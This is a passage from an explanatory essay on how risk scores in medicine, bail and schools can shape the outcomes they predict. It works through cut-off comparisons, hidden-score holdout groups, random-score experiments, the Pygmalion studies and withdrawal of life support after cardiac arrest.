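The calculation assumes that the cut-off affects heart attacks only through the drug. It would be wrong if patients also stopped smoking because their score was high, or if doctors adjusted borderline scores to get the drug for patients they were worried about. A comparison at the cut-off could also miss harm that is greatest among people with the worst outlook, as it might be when doctors withhold life support because of a score.

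### Lenient and strict judges

Bail decisions offer another natural comparison, despite the problem of selective labels. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants but release different numbers of them.

Suppose each judge hears 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 offend before trial. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 offend. The 20 extra releases led to 8 extra offences, so defendants whose release depended on the judge had a 40% risk. This estimate holds even if the judges noticed things that nobody recorded, because the two groups of 100 were alike before the judges saw them. It assumes that the strict judge releases nobody whom the lenient judge would detain, and that the judges do not affect offending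 in other ways, such as by setting different conditions for release.

Researchers can use the same records to compare a scoring system with a judge. They take the 90 people the lenient judge released and count the 20 with the highest scores as detained. If 13 of those 20 offended, that leaves 5 offenders among the other 70. The strict judge also released 70 people, but 10 of them offended, so the system chose better. Researchers don't have to guess any missing outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 90.

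Bail is an unusually easy case because detention prevents almost all new offences outside jail, so researchers have to estimate only what happens after release. In medicine they usually have to estimate the outcomes under both actions. Even in bail, this comparison cannot show what would happen if the system released some of the 10 defendants whom the lenient judge detained. It also depends on some judges being more lenient than others. If every judge began to follow the same score, new records would no longer contain those differences.

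### Correcting an alert's hit rate

The methods so far estimate the outcome of one action, whereas foresight concerns what would happen in ordinary practice without the scores. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows how to measure foresight for alerts already in use.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and its software raises an alert for the 100 it predicts will die. The alerts lead staff to treat 50 extra patients. Thirty of the 100 die, as do 45 of the other 900. The recorded hit rate, meaning the share of alerts followed by a death, is 30%.

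Write D for death and A for an alert, and let CE(M) stand for the change in the overall death rate that the model causes. The correction takes four steps:

1. The recorded death rate is P(D), so without the alerts it would have been P(D) − CE(M).
2. If the model affects care only through alerts, patients without an alert would have had the same outcomes. Their deaths make up P(D | no A) × P(no A).
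3. Subtracting these deaths from the total leaves the deaths that would have occurred among the patients with alerts. Dividing by the share of patients with alerts gives the hit rate without influence, P(D | A) − CE(M)/P(A).
4. The model changes outcomes only for patients whose treatment it changes. If the treatment has the same average effect on patients treated before and after launch, CE(M) is that effect multiplied by the rise in the share of patients treated.

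If the treatment cuts the risk of death by 40 percentage points, CE(M) is −0.40 × 0.05 = −0.02. The hit rate without influence is then

0.30 − (−0.02)/0.10 = 0.50.

If the treatment instead raises the risk by 40 points, CE(M) is +0.02 and the hit rate is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

| | As recorded | Without the alerts, if treatment cuts risk by 40 points | Without the alerts, if treatment raises risk by 40 points |
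|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 patients with alerts | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Deaths among the other 900 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 40% | 53% | 18% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The same records therefore support opposite conclusions. In the middle column, the software was much better than it looks, and the alerts saved 20 lives. In the right-hand column, it was only slightly better than guessing, and acting on its alerts caused 20 of the 30 deaths that seemed to confirm them. Harm that large is possible even though few hospitals would knowingly give such a harmful treatment, because the "treatment" in the formula can be any change in care. Withdrawing life support, for example, could easily raise the risk of death by 40 points.

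Ansari and colleagues illustrate the size of the problem with a published model that warns when hospital patients are getting worse. They took real records and simulated doctors who acted on the alerts. As the doctors treated more patients and the treatment worked better, the model's measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions had not changed. It fell below 0.5 because treatment prevented events among patients with high scores, so the remaining events were mostly among patients with low scores. In a separate simulation of a million patients, the corrected figures stayed close to the true values. This confirms the algebra, but the researchers had built the simulation to fit the method.

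In a real hospital, the corrected hit rate is only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect. The error in the hit rate equals the error in that estimate multiplied by the number of extra treatments per alert, which is 0.5 here. If a hospital estimates from its records that treatment cuts risk by 40 percentage points, but the true reduction is 10, the corrected hit rate will be 50% when it should be 35%.

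Ansari and colleagues suggest that this error almost disappears when capacity is fixed. If an intensive care unit is always full, alerts can change who gets a bed but not how many patients do, so the number of extra treatments is close to zero. Their suggestion is too optimistic because a bed given to a patient with an alert may be taken from a patient without one, whose risk then rises. That breaks the assumption in step 2 that alerts do not affect other patients. The error in the estimated effect may also differ between the patients who gain beds and those who lose them, in which case it no longer cancels out.

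### Hidden reasons for treatment

Weighting and most estimates of treatment effects assume exchangeability, and no one can check from the records whether it holds. In the hotline example, half of the 20 uninvestigated families with earlier reports had another report, so the method assigns a 50% risk to all 100 families with earlier reports. But staff may have left those 20 alone because the callers sounded calm. If the other 80 would have had a 70% risk without an investigation, the true average is 66%, and the county's records would be the same as if it were 50%.

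Coston and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable for their hotline because the data contain most of the information that staff use. That is more plausible for a telephone service with over 1,000 recorded facts per call than for an intensive care unit, where doctors can see and examine the patient. Recording more facts can help, but van Geloven and colleagues warn that some additions make things worse. A study of 17 million British adults appeared to show that smokers were less likely to die of covid-19. This was probably because the model also included lung disease, which smoking causes, and so hid part of the harm. The researchers had warned against reading the result this way, but French policymakers nearly left smokers out of measures to protect vulnerable people.

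Researchers can sometimes detect hidden confounding, but they can never rule it out. If trials have shown that a drug lowers risk and a method applied to the records finds that the drug raises it, something is wrong with the records or the method. This check only works for treatments that have been tested in a trial.

### When everyone gets the same treatment

The positivity assumption fails wherever staff follow a strict rule. If a hospital never gives ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, its new records contain no such patients on ECMO, and reweighting the records can't make up for their absence. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identified the same lack of overlap when a person's features fully determine their score. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases where the decision is nearly certain, since staff already know what to do. Leaving out such cases is a serious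 loss when studying self-fulfilling predictions, because a mistaken belief that treatment is futile is hardest to discover when everybody shares it.

The same difficulty arises with pneumonia patients who have asthma. Suppose doctors sent 98 of 100 such patients to intensive care and 2 home. Each of the 2 would have to represent 50 patients, so the estimated risk at home would be 0% if both survived, 50% if one died and 100% if both died. The best-known argument for predicting the outcome of each action therefore relies on a case where the records may contain little evidence about one of the actions. Zezulka and Genin accept that statistical methods struggle with actions that nobody has tried.

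### When a model checks its own assumptions

Developers can take a treatment's effect from published trials instead of estimating it from records. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this for heart disease in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, using the records of 4 million people in the UK. They give the example of an invented 65-year-old woman with diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model gives her a ten-year risk of 17.7% if she takes blood pressure drugs and 15.3% if she does not. When the researchers fix the drugs' effect at a value from trials, the risks become 12.8% with the drugs and 17.3% without.

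When Jane returns after three months on the drugs, her blood pressure is 120, and the same model now gives her an 11.1% risk if she continues taking them. This estimate counts the benefit twice, once because she takes the drugs and again because her blood pressure is lower. Sperrin and colleagues solve this by continuing to enter her blood pressure from before treatment.

Testing such a model is harder. To check its predictions of risk without drugs, the researchers need to know what would have happened to people who took the drugs if they hadn't. They calculate this using the same drug effects they built into the model, so the test is partly circular. For example, suppose 10 of 100 patients on a drug have a heart attack, and the developers assume that the drug halves the risk. Their model predicts 20 heart attacks without it. To test this, they double the 10 recorded cases, get 20, and conclude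 that the model is perfectly calibrated. If the drug really does nothing, the right figure is 10, but the model still passes the test.

Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge this and tried two other checks. First, they changed the assumed effects in the test, which made almost no difference to accuracy across the whole population. This is weak reassurance, because only about 7% of the people were taking blood pressure drugs at the start, so the assumption probably had little effect on most people's outcomes. Second, they used a weighting method that does not rely on the built-in effects, under which their most elaborate model was poorly calibrated. But a few people had enormous weights, and the method reversed the expected effects of the treatments, so this test was not reliable either. They conclude that testing such models without circularity remains difficult.

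### When the prediction changes the treatment itself

Even perfect predictions for each action can influence outcomes. Zezulka and Genin assume that a prediction affects which action people choose but not how well that action works. They note that this assumption could fail if doctors who hear that a patient will do well in hospital become complacent and provide worse care there, or if a patient who overhears a bad prognosis responds less well to treatment. They consider the assumption realistic when the people who choose the treatment don't provide it, and when staff keep predictions private or communicate them sensitively.

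Many schools do not meet the first condition. In Rosenthal and Jacobson's experiment, the teachers who received the predictions also taught the children. A teacher who sees that a pupil has a predicted 40% risk of failing with extra lessons and 60% without might put less effort into those lessons. The 40% figure would then be wrong, even though the teacher gave the recommended lessons.

### Is a single forecast ever enough?

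Some philosophers see the difficulty of estimating these separate risks as a reason to keep ordinary forecasts. Zezulka and Genin discuss one such argument by Grote and Buchholz, who point to decisions that do not affect the predicted event. For example, a weather forecast helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella, but carrying one does not affect the rain. Zezulka and Genin agree that such cases exist. They do not try to estimate how often forecasts cause harm in other cases, which they say is an empirical question.

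A single risk estimate may also be enough for some medical decisions. Van Geloven and colleagues note that if a patient's risk without treatment is low, doctors may decide that treatment is unnecessary without knowing exactly how well it works. But an ordinary forecast does not provide the risk without treatment. Using one instead assumes that treatment made little difference to past patients, and developers rarely state this assumption. The best argument for the view is that people can at least examine and dispute an assumption that is written down.

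Randomised trials remove much of the guesswork, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues write that purely predictive methods can give the risk under each treatment only if they use trial data. However, trials often exclude many kinds of patients and may be too small for individual predictions. Doctors would also refuse to run some trials, such as one that sent home randomly chosen pneumonia patients with asthma to measure their risk there.

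## The view that only experiments can settle the question

An experiment can randomise the use of a score instead of the treatment. If a lottery decides which patients' scores doctors see, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. A large difference in their outcomes then almost certainly comes from the use of the scores.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) argues that most systems already in use have no comparable alternative. Records of what staff did help somewhat, but it is hard to tell how much the score influenced a decision. Still, the claim that only experiments can settle the question goes a little too far, because cut-offs and differences in judges' leniency sometimes mean that similar people are treated differently largely by chance, though only in some places and for some people.

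### Four designs

| Design | Who sees the scores | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running before launch | Nobody | How well the system predicts outcomes under current practice |
| Hidden-score group after launch | Staff see all scores except those of randomly chosen people | How well the system predicts without its own influence, and how much its use changes outcomes |
| Random scores | Staff see scores that chance assigned | Whether a high or low score changes the outcome of the person who gets it |
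| Randomised use | Only randomly chosen clinics, doctors or judges see the scores | Whether people fare better when staff use the system |

In a silent run, software scores current patients but their doctors don't see the results. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto, for a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. On images set aside from the original data, the model's AUC was 0.90. When researchers ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. This was mainly because the original images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNGs. Once the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85, and in a further silent run it was 0.91.

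The doctors did not see the predictions, so the predictions cannot have caused any of the operations. But the model counted a kidney as blocked if surgeons eventually operated on it, so the silent run shows that the model can predict surgeons' decisions, not that the operations were necessary.

Other hospitals have done the same on a larger scale. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports six months of silent predictions for 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance on how to run such tests and wide differences in what researchers report.

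Staff do not see the model's scores during a silent run, so the run cannot measure how they would use them. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, argues that the ultimate test of a medical model is the effect of using it, not its accuracy on new patients.

A hidden-score group can measure both. Suppose a hospital scores 10,000 patients and hides the scores of 1,000 of them, chosen by lot.

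| | Scores hidden | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high score | 100 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 40 (40%) | 495 (55%) |
| Patients with a low score | 900 | 8,100 |
| Deaths among them | 45 (5%) | 405 (5%) |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The AUC of 0.70 measures how well the scores predict outcomes they don't influence, and the other 0.05 arises because showing the scores changes outcomes. Showing them leads to 15 additional deaths for every 100 patients with a high score, or about 135 in total. Because the group whose scores are hidden includes only 100 patients with high scores, the true figure could be between about 5 and 25 per 100.

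In the school example, hiding the scores would show which world the district is in. Among pupils whose scores were hidden, 60% of those with high scores and 10% of the rest would still drop out in world A, compared with 20% of both groups in world B.

Randomising whole clinics or officials makes it possible to measure a system's broader effects. A new system can change how staff divide their time among all their patients, including those with low scores or none. Comparing patients within one clinic can miss these effects. Comparing clinics that use the system with clinics that do not includes them.

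### Assigning scores by coin flip

Random scores isolate influence completely, because a coin flip has no foresight. Brandon Gower-Winter and Georg Krempl set out a test of this kind in *Actions Have Consequences*, published in July 2026:

1. Give each person a prediction of "yes" or "no" at random.
2. Let staff act on it as they normally would, and record the outcome.
3. Compare how often the outcome occurs in the two groups, using a standard check (a chi-squared test) of whether chance could easily explain the difference.

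The coin flip is essential because a system's own predictions put different kinds of people into the two groups, so their outcomes would differ even if nobody had seen the predictions.

Suppose a share α₀ of the people given a "no" have the outcome, and a share α₁ of those given a "yes". The number of people needed in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where 3.841 is the value that the test result must reach to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the rates are 10% and 15%, this gives 3.841 × 0.4375 / 0.005, or about 340 people per group. If they are 10% and 11%, it gives about 7,200. An effect one fifth the size needs more than 20 times as many people.

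These sizes give only about even odds of detecting the effect, because the formula sets the expected result equal to the threshold, and chance will push the actual result below it about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, researchers need roughly twice as many people, or about 700 and 15,000 per group.

However many people an experiment includes, some effects will be too small for it to detect reliably. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the combinations of rates that an experiment of a given size can't tell apart. Starting from a rate of 10%, an experiment with 100 people per group has even odds of detecting a rise to 20%. With 1,000 per group, it has even odds of detecting a rise to 12.8%, and with 10,000, a rise to about 10.9%. A small experiment that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a score is harmless. With 100 people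 per group, it would probably fail to detect that a score had raised the death rate from 10% to 17%.

The researchers also study a case where only predictions that would otherwise be wrong affect the outcome, as when doctors give up on a patient who would have recovered. Suppose half of all patients would die anyway, and one in ten of these otherwise wrong predictions comes true because of its influence. Then 55% of patients randomly assigned a prediction of death die, compared with 45% of those randomly assigned a prediction of survival. The test would need about 190 patients per group.

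The test compares group averages, so opposite effects can cancel out. If a high score leads staff to help some people and neglect just as many others, the groups being compared may still have the same overall rate. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that in such settings their test can prove that predictions have influence but not that they have none. Researchers could compare smaller groups of similar people, but they would need data on many more people.

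Gower-Winter and Krempl knew of no dataset built to study this question, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended clothes on the page at random. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. The men's effect was so weak that the test detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000. The test can therefore work on real records, but a position on a web page is a poor substitute for a prediction about a person.

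### The pupils who were about to bloom

Rosenthal and Jacobson's 1968 experiment with teachers was an early test of random predictions. *Pygmalion in the Classroom* explains that the test said to have identified the promising pupils did not exist. Collins's *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophesies* reports that the children named as promising gained 12 IQ points on average, while the others gained 8. The effect seemed largest among the youngest. Discover's *Being Honest About the Pygmalion Effect* reports that the named first-graders gained more than 27 points.

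Later experiments often failed to find the effect. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) reports that Rosenthal himself tried again at another school and found no benefit. It also cites Lee Jussim and Kent Harber's count, in which only slightly more than a third of the replications succeeded. If the labels did nothing, about one experiment in 20 should have succeeded by chance. The higher success rate suggests that the effect is real but many experiments were too small to detect it, although journals may also have been more willing to publish the successes.

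Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, reviewed 35 years of this research and concluded that teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results more because the expectations are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. They describe self-fulfilling effects as real but typically small, and more likely to fade than to build up. The effects may be much stronger among pupils from stigmatised groups.

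The effect also depends on what teachers already know about their pupils. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 experiments and found a substantial effect only when teachers received the label before forming their own impressions. Simply Psychology's *Pygmalion Effect* reports that two weeks of contact with the pupils was enough to override the label. If risk scores work the same way, they will have more influence on an official who has never met the person than on a doctor who has treated them for a month.

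Rosenthal and Jacobson gave out only favourable labels, so their experiment gives no direct evidence about the unfavourable labels that dropout software produces. Few schools would let researchers test those by telling teachers that randomly chosen children were likely to fail.

### Using both halves of a trial

Some trials randomise the help people receive instead of the scores staff see. Michigan Medicine, a university hospital, phones patients after they go home to try to prevent readmissions. It wanted to know whether a new model from the software company Epic predicted readmission better than the LACE index, the score it already used. But the calls might prevent some of the readmissions that the models predicted.

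The hospital randomised which patients got a call, because stopping the calls for a while would have left the team that makes them with nothing to do. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that researchers usually test a model only on the patients who got no call, which wastes the rest of the data. They propose a way to use both groups.

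Suppose each group has 50 frail patients, to whom the model gives a high score, and 50 others with a low score.

| | No call | Call |
|---|---|---|
| Frail patients readmitted | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Other patients readmitted | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The model's accuracy without calls is 0.70. If the researchers simply averaged the two groups, they would get 0.65 and underrate it. Chen and colleagues correct the figures for the patients who got a call in two ways, and average the results:

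- **Reweighting.** They use the patients without a call to estimate each person's risk. A frail patient has a 40% risk, so each frail patient who got a call counts as 0.4 of a readmission and 0.6 of a non-readmission. The 50 frail patients then count as 20 readmissions.
- **Undoing the effect.** They estimate how much a call lowers each person's risk and add the prevented cases back. A call cuts a frail patient's risk by 20 points, which adds 10 readmissions to the 10 on record.

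Both corrections restore the AUC to 0.70. The final estimate is a weighted average of this figure and the one from patients without a call.

The real trial had 1,518 patients. About 19% of the patients who didn't get a call were readmitted, compared with 17% of those who did. The usual method needed more than 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of showing that Epic's model was better than LACE, while the new method needed 200.

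Nobody knows the models' true accuracy in this trial, so the saving does not prove that the new method gives the right answer. Simple averaging, which is biased, also reduced the number needed, to about 500. A better check used 15,806 records of urinary infections for which laboratories had tested the bacteria against more than one antibiotic, so the researchers knew what would have happened under either of two drugs. On samples of up to 1,000 patients, the new method ranked models more accurately than the usual one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its success still depends on good estimates of each person's risk and of the effect of treatment.

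This kind of trial measures how well a model predicts readmission when nobody gets a call. If the hospital would have called some patients even without the scores, that isn't the same as how well the model predicts what would have happened without them.

### Do judges decide better with advice?

In the Dane County bail trial, seeing the algorithm's recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues could measure this even though nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved if they had been released without having to pay.

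Suppose each half of a trial has 100 people, W of whom would not offend if released. W is unknown, but it is about the same in both halves because the lottery assigned people to them at random.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and offended (error) | 14 | 15 |
| Released and did not offend | 56 | 60 |
| Given cash bail needlessly (error) | W − 56 | W − 60 |
| Total errors | W − 42 | W − 45 |

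The advice prevents three errors per 100 people, whatever W is.

The actual trial data covered 1,891 cases. The judge agreed with the algorithm in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 76% after seeing it. Advice that changes so few decisions can't do much good or harm. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review, likewise found that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. But a small average effect can hide opposite effects in different groups. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the advice made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

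The algorithm alone made more errors than the judge mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would not have offended. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same fault in Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024. Newer language models might do better.

The result is weaker evidence that the judge decided better than it seems, because lenient decisions score better on this measure. Only about 5% of people in the trial went on to commit a violent crime. If the rate would be similar with everyone released, releasing everyone would be wrong about 5% of the time. On that assumption, the judge, who imposed cash bail on 25% of people without advice from the algorithm, must have been wrong at least 20% of the time. The algorithm recommended cash bail for an even larger share, 36%.

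The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of error is. For violent crime, the judge does better than the algorithm if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as a wrongful release. For missed court dates the threshold is 1.63, so the judge's advantage is uncertain if the two errors count equally. The data covered only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

### Is it fair to withhold a score?

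An experiment with a hidden-score group is often meant to find out whether the score helps. The most common objection to such a group, that its members lose the benefit of the score, assumes that the score does help. In the example of the 10,000 patients, those whose scores the hospital hid fared better than those whose scores it showed.

The objection is stronger once a trial has shown that a score helps. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the model will still need updating as patients and medicine change. If developers retrain it on people whose care it has already influenced, it can become inaccurate for everybody. Hiding the scores of a small group limits the harm to those few people. Retraining only on people who had a score but received no treatment would not avoid the problem, because staff had reasons for not treating them.

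The group can also be small. Suppose N people need a score over some period, and the developer hides the scores of n of them and trains the next model on their outcomes. The total harm is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average harm to a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average harm to a person whose score comes from a model trained on n people. A larger hidden group means that more people go without a score, but it makes the next model better.

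For example, suppose that going without a score causes 2 more bad outcomes per 1,000 people than an ideal score would, and that a model trained on n people causes 0.5/n more per person than the ideal. With 400,000 people, the best size for the hidden group is about

√(0.5 × 400,000 / 0.002) = 10,000.

Hiding the scores then causes 20 extra bad outcomes, and the model's remaining errors cause about 20 among everyone else. With four times as many people, the best size for the group with hidden scores only doubles, so its share falls from 2.5% to 1.25%.

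Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin to prevent it. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best group size was 10,271, or 2.6%. A second estimation method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little. The researchers advise making the group too large rather than too small, because a badly trained model can do harm quickly.

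By their figures, hiding the scores would cause roughly 15 to 30 extra cases of pre-eclampsia in the hidden group. These numbers are only illustrative, because the researchers had to simulate the model's training data and their formula appears to have aspirin removing 63% of the risk, although they state that it removes 37%. Still, a group of this size would also help measure foresight, since its roughly 230 cases would be enough to estimate an AUC of 0.80 to within about 0.035 either way.

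The calculation minimises total harm but does not justify making these particular women bear the risk for the benefit of later patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable, and that people there must make do with a worse model. They think hidden groups are easier to justify for less serious conditions, such as tooth decay, where ordinary care already finds most cases.

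Random scores are harder to defend than hidden ones, because staff may act on information that the researchers know is meaningless. Trials like the one in Michigan are easier to defend. The hospital could make as many calls as before, and the university's ethics board did not require patients' consent because the calls were already part of normal care.

### When the hidden group learns from the rest

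Doctors who see scores for most of their patients may start to guess the hidden ones. If they notice that the software always gives a high score to patients with kidney failure, they may treat a patient with kidney failure as if they had seen a high score, even when the score is hidden.

This contamination makes the software's influence on deaths look like accurate prediction. In the earlier example, 40% of patients with high scores died when the hospital hid their scores, and 55% died when it showed them. Suppose doctors correctly guess half of the hidden high scores and act on them. The death rate among patients with hidden high scores then rises to 47.5%, so the measured harm falls by half, from 15 percentage points to 7.5. The software's AUC among all patients with hidden scores also rises, from 0.70 to 0.73.

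Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not very worried about this. They argue that if doctors have permanently changed how they work, the change is part of current practice and the next model should learn from it. That is reasonable if the goal is to update a model, but it doesn't help much in finding out whether the model is self-fulfilling, because the group whose scores are hidden no longer represents practice without the scores.

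The usual remedy is to randomise doctors or clinics, so that nobody treats both kinds of patient. This requires more patients, because those at the same clinic tend to resemble one another. In a trial with 20 clinics and 100 patients at each, if 2% of the variation in outcomes lies between clinics, the 2,000 patients provide only as much information as about 670 independent ones. Some contamination can remain, because clinics may compete for the same intensive care beds or swap staff.

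### Small samples and results that expire

Many trials are too small to detect modest effects. *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials* reviewed 65 trials of medical prediction tools published up to October 2020 and found a median size of 435 people. By Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula, a trial of that size has only a 50% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 10% to about 16%.

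The most harmful effects are easier to detect. If showing a score raises deaths from 40% to 60%, a trial with about 100 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting it. Hospitals that use the same software can also combine their results if their staff respond to it in similar ways. For rare outcomes or weak effects, an adequate experiment may be too expensive. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that using a predictive model may then be inappropriate unless some other method can detect its influence. That seems too strict for a score that has clear benefits and could do only slight harm, but it is sensible where a small increase in risk would affect millions of people.

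Even a large trial describes only the staff, patients and software of its time. Doctors may trust a score more after a few years, or a new drug may make a previously untreatable condition treatable, so a trial from 2022 may be a poor guide to the same software in 2026.

One answer is to keep a small hidden group permanently and choose new members by lot in each period. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would instead form a group shortly before each update, so that the data are recent. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the avoidable harm from their approach grows more slowly than the population if developers update the model more often as the population grows. With eight times as many people, the harm is about four times as great. If developers never update the model, or if they retrain it on outcomes it has influenced, the harm is eight times as great.

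A permanent hidden group does not help much when outcomes take years to appear. QRISK3 predicts heart disease over ten years, so researchers who chose a group in 2026 would not have full results until 2036, when doctors might be using a different score. Researchers could look at earlier signs, such as blood pressure after one year, but they would then have to assume that a score's effect on blood pressure reliably predicts its effect on heart disease.

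## How far predictions shape outcomes in medicine

Hiding scores at random is the most direct way to measure a prediction's influence, but it is not always possible. No hospital would choose at random which coma patients to take off life support, so researchers have to estimate the influence of a poor prognosis after cardiac arrest in other ways. Their estimates are much less certain than the results of a trial.

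### Life support after cardiac arrest

Doctors can often restart a heart that has stopped, but by then the brain may have gone without oxygen for too long. If the patient stays in a coma, doctors test reflexes, brain activity and blood, and scan the brain. When the results look bad, they and the family often decide to withdraw life support, and the patient almost always dies. In *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* (2026), doctors withdrew life support from 69 patients because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 68 of them died in hospital. A forecast of death would have been right for 99% of these patients, whatever the state of their brains. Mertens, King and colleagues point out in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2022) that doctors cannot learn from such a prognosis when it is wrong.

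Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked specialists to estimate what would have happened if treatment had continued. Their records covered 2,391 patients treated at one centre in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022 while in a coma after cardiac arrest. Of these patients, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 were discharged unresponsive or declared brain-dead. The other 1,431 died, 867 of them after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis and 564 from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included the 564 because doctors may have held back some treatments from them too.

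Three or four specialists from an international panel of 38 reviewed each of the 1,431 cases. Each specialist separately estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one specialist gave this chance or higher | Every specialist did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 913 patients (64%) | 227 patients (16%) |
| 5% | 443 patients (31%) | 70 patients (5%) |
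| 10% | 203 patients (14%) | 18 patients (1%) |

The 64% figure is the share of patients to whom at least one specialist gave a 1% or higher chance of recovery, not the share who would have recovered. Giving each patient the highest chance in the table that every specialist accepted yields a rough minimum of about 6 recoveries, based on 10% for 18 patients, 5% for another 52 and 1% for another 157. Using the most hopeful specialist's estimates instead gives about 37. Both totals would be higher if many estimates were well above these thresholds.

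The specialists may also have been wrong. They knew that the patients had died, and they had gained their experience in a field where withdrawal hides mistakes. Those who worked at the hospital that treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders did. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the specialists the outcome. The typical estimate for these patients was above 50%, so the specialists could recognise a good outlook, but this doesn't show whether patients given a 5% chance of recovery really had a 5% chance. Without the specialists' judgements, the records show only that between 26% and 86% of the 2,391 patients could have recovered. The share is 26% if everyone whose outcome was uncertain would have died anyway, and 86% if all of them would have lived.

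### Countries and hospitals that keep treating

Better evidence comes from places where doctors rarely withdraw life support. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (Youn, Park and colleagues, 2022) used a Korean registry of 1,373 patients, only 12 of whom had life support withdrawn. Korean law has permitted withdrawal since 2018, but some hospitals still avoid it. The Seoul hospital studied in *Hyperacute Cytokine Kinetics and Early Interleukin-10 Elevation as Predictors of Neurological Outcome* allows withdrawal only for organ donation.

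Of 660 Korean patients who were still unconscious on the fourth day, 108 (16%) could manage daily life independently six months later. In Pittsburgh, doctors who withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis typically did so after 76 hours, also on the fourth day. The Korean recovery rate can't be applied directly to the Pittsburgh patients, because doctors there withdrew life support from those who looked worst.

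The Korean records can also be used to test the warning signs that doctors use. Under European guidelines, a poor outcome is likely if a patient has at least two signs from a list that includes absent eye reflexes, certain patterns of brain activity and a high blood level of NSE, a protein that damaged nerve cells release. About 320 of the 660 patients met this standard and none of them had a good recovery, so the true chance of a good recovery for such patients is probably no higher than about 1%. Of the other 340 or so patients, 108 (about 32%) recovered well. Single signs were less reliable. For example, of the 99 patients who had a brain scan and later recovered well, 9 had shown widespread swelling on the scan.

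In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals. All were still in a coma after three days, and none had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Of the 15 patients with two or more warning signs in the first week, one had a good outcome. By the end of the second week, that patient no longer had any of the signs, and none of the 16 patients who then had two or more had a good outcome. With only 16 patients, this result would not be surprising even if the true chance of a good outcome were 15%.

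Goetze and colleagues also looked at 39 patients whom they had left out because doctors withdrew life support early. These patients' test results were as bad as or worse than those of patients who did poorly despite continued treatment. 48% lacked a normal brain response to nerve stimulation, compared with 7% of the patients who did poorly and none of those who did well. This suggests, but does not prove, that most of these withdrawals resembled Avery's case, in which the patient would have died anyway. Doctors and families knew every patient's test results, which may have led to less intensive treatment for some. The same could be true in Korea.

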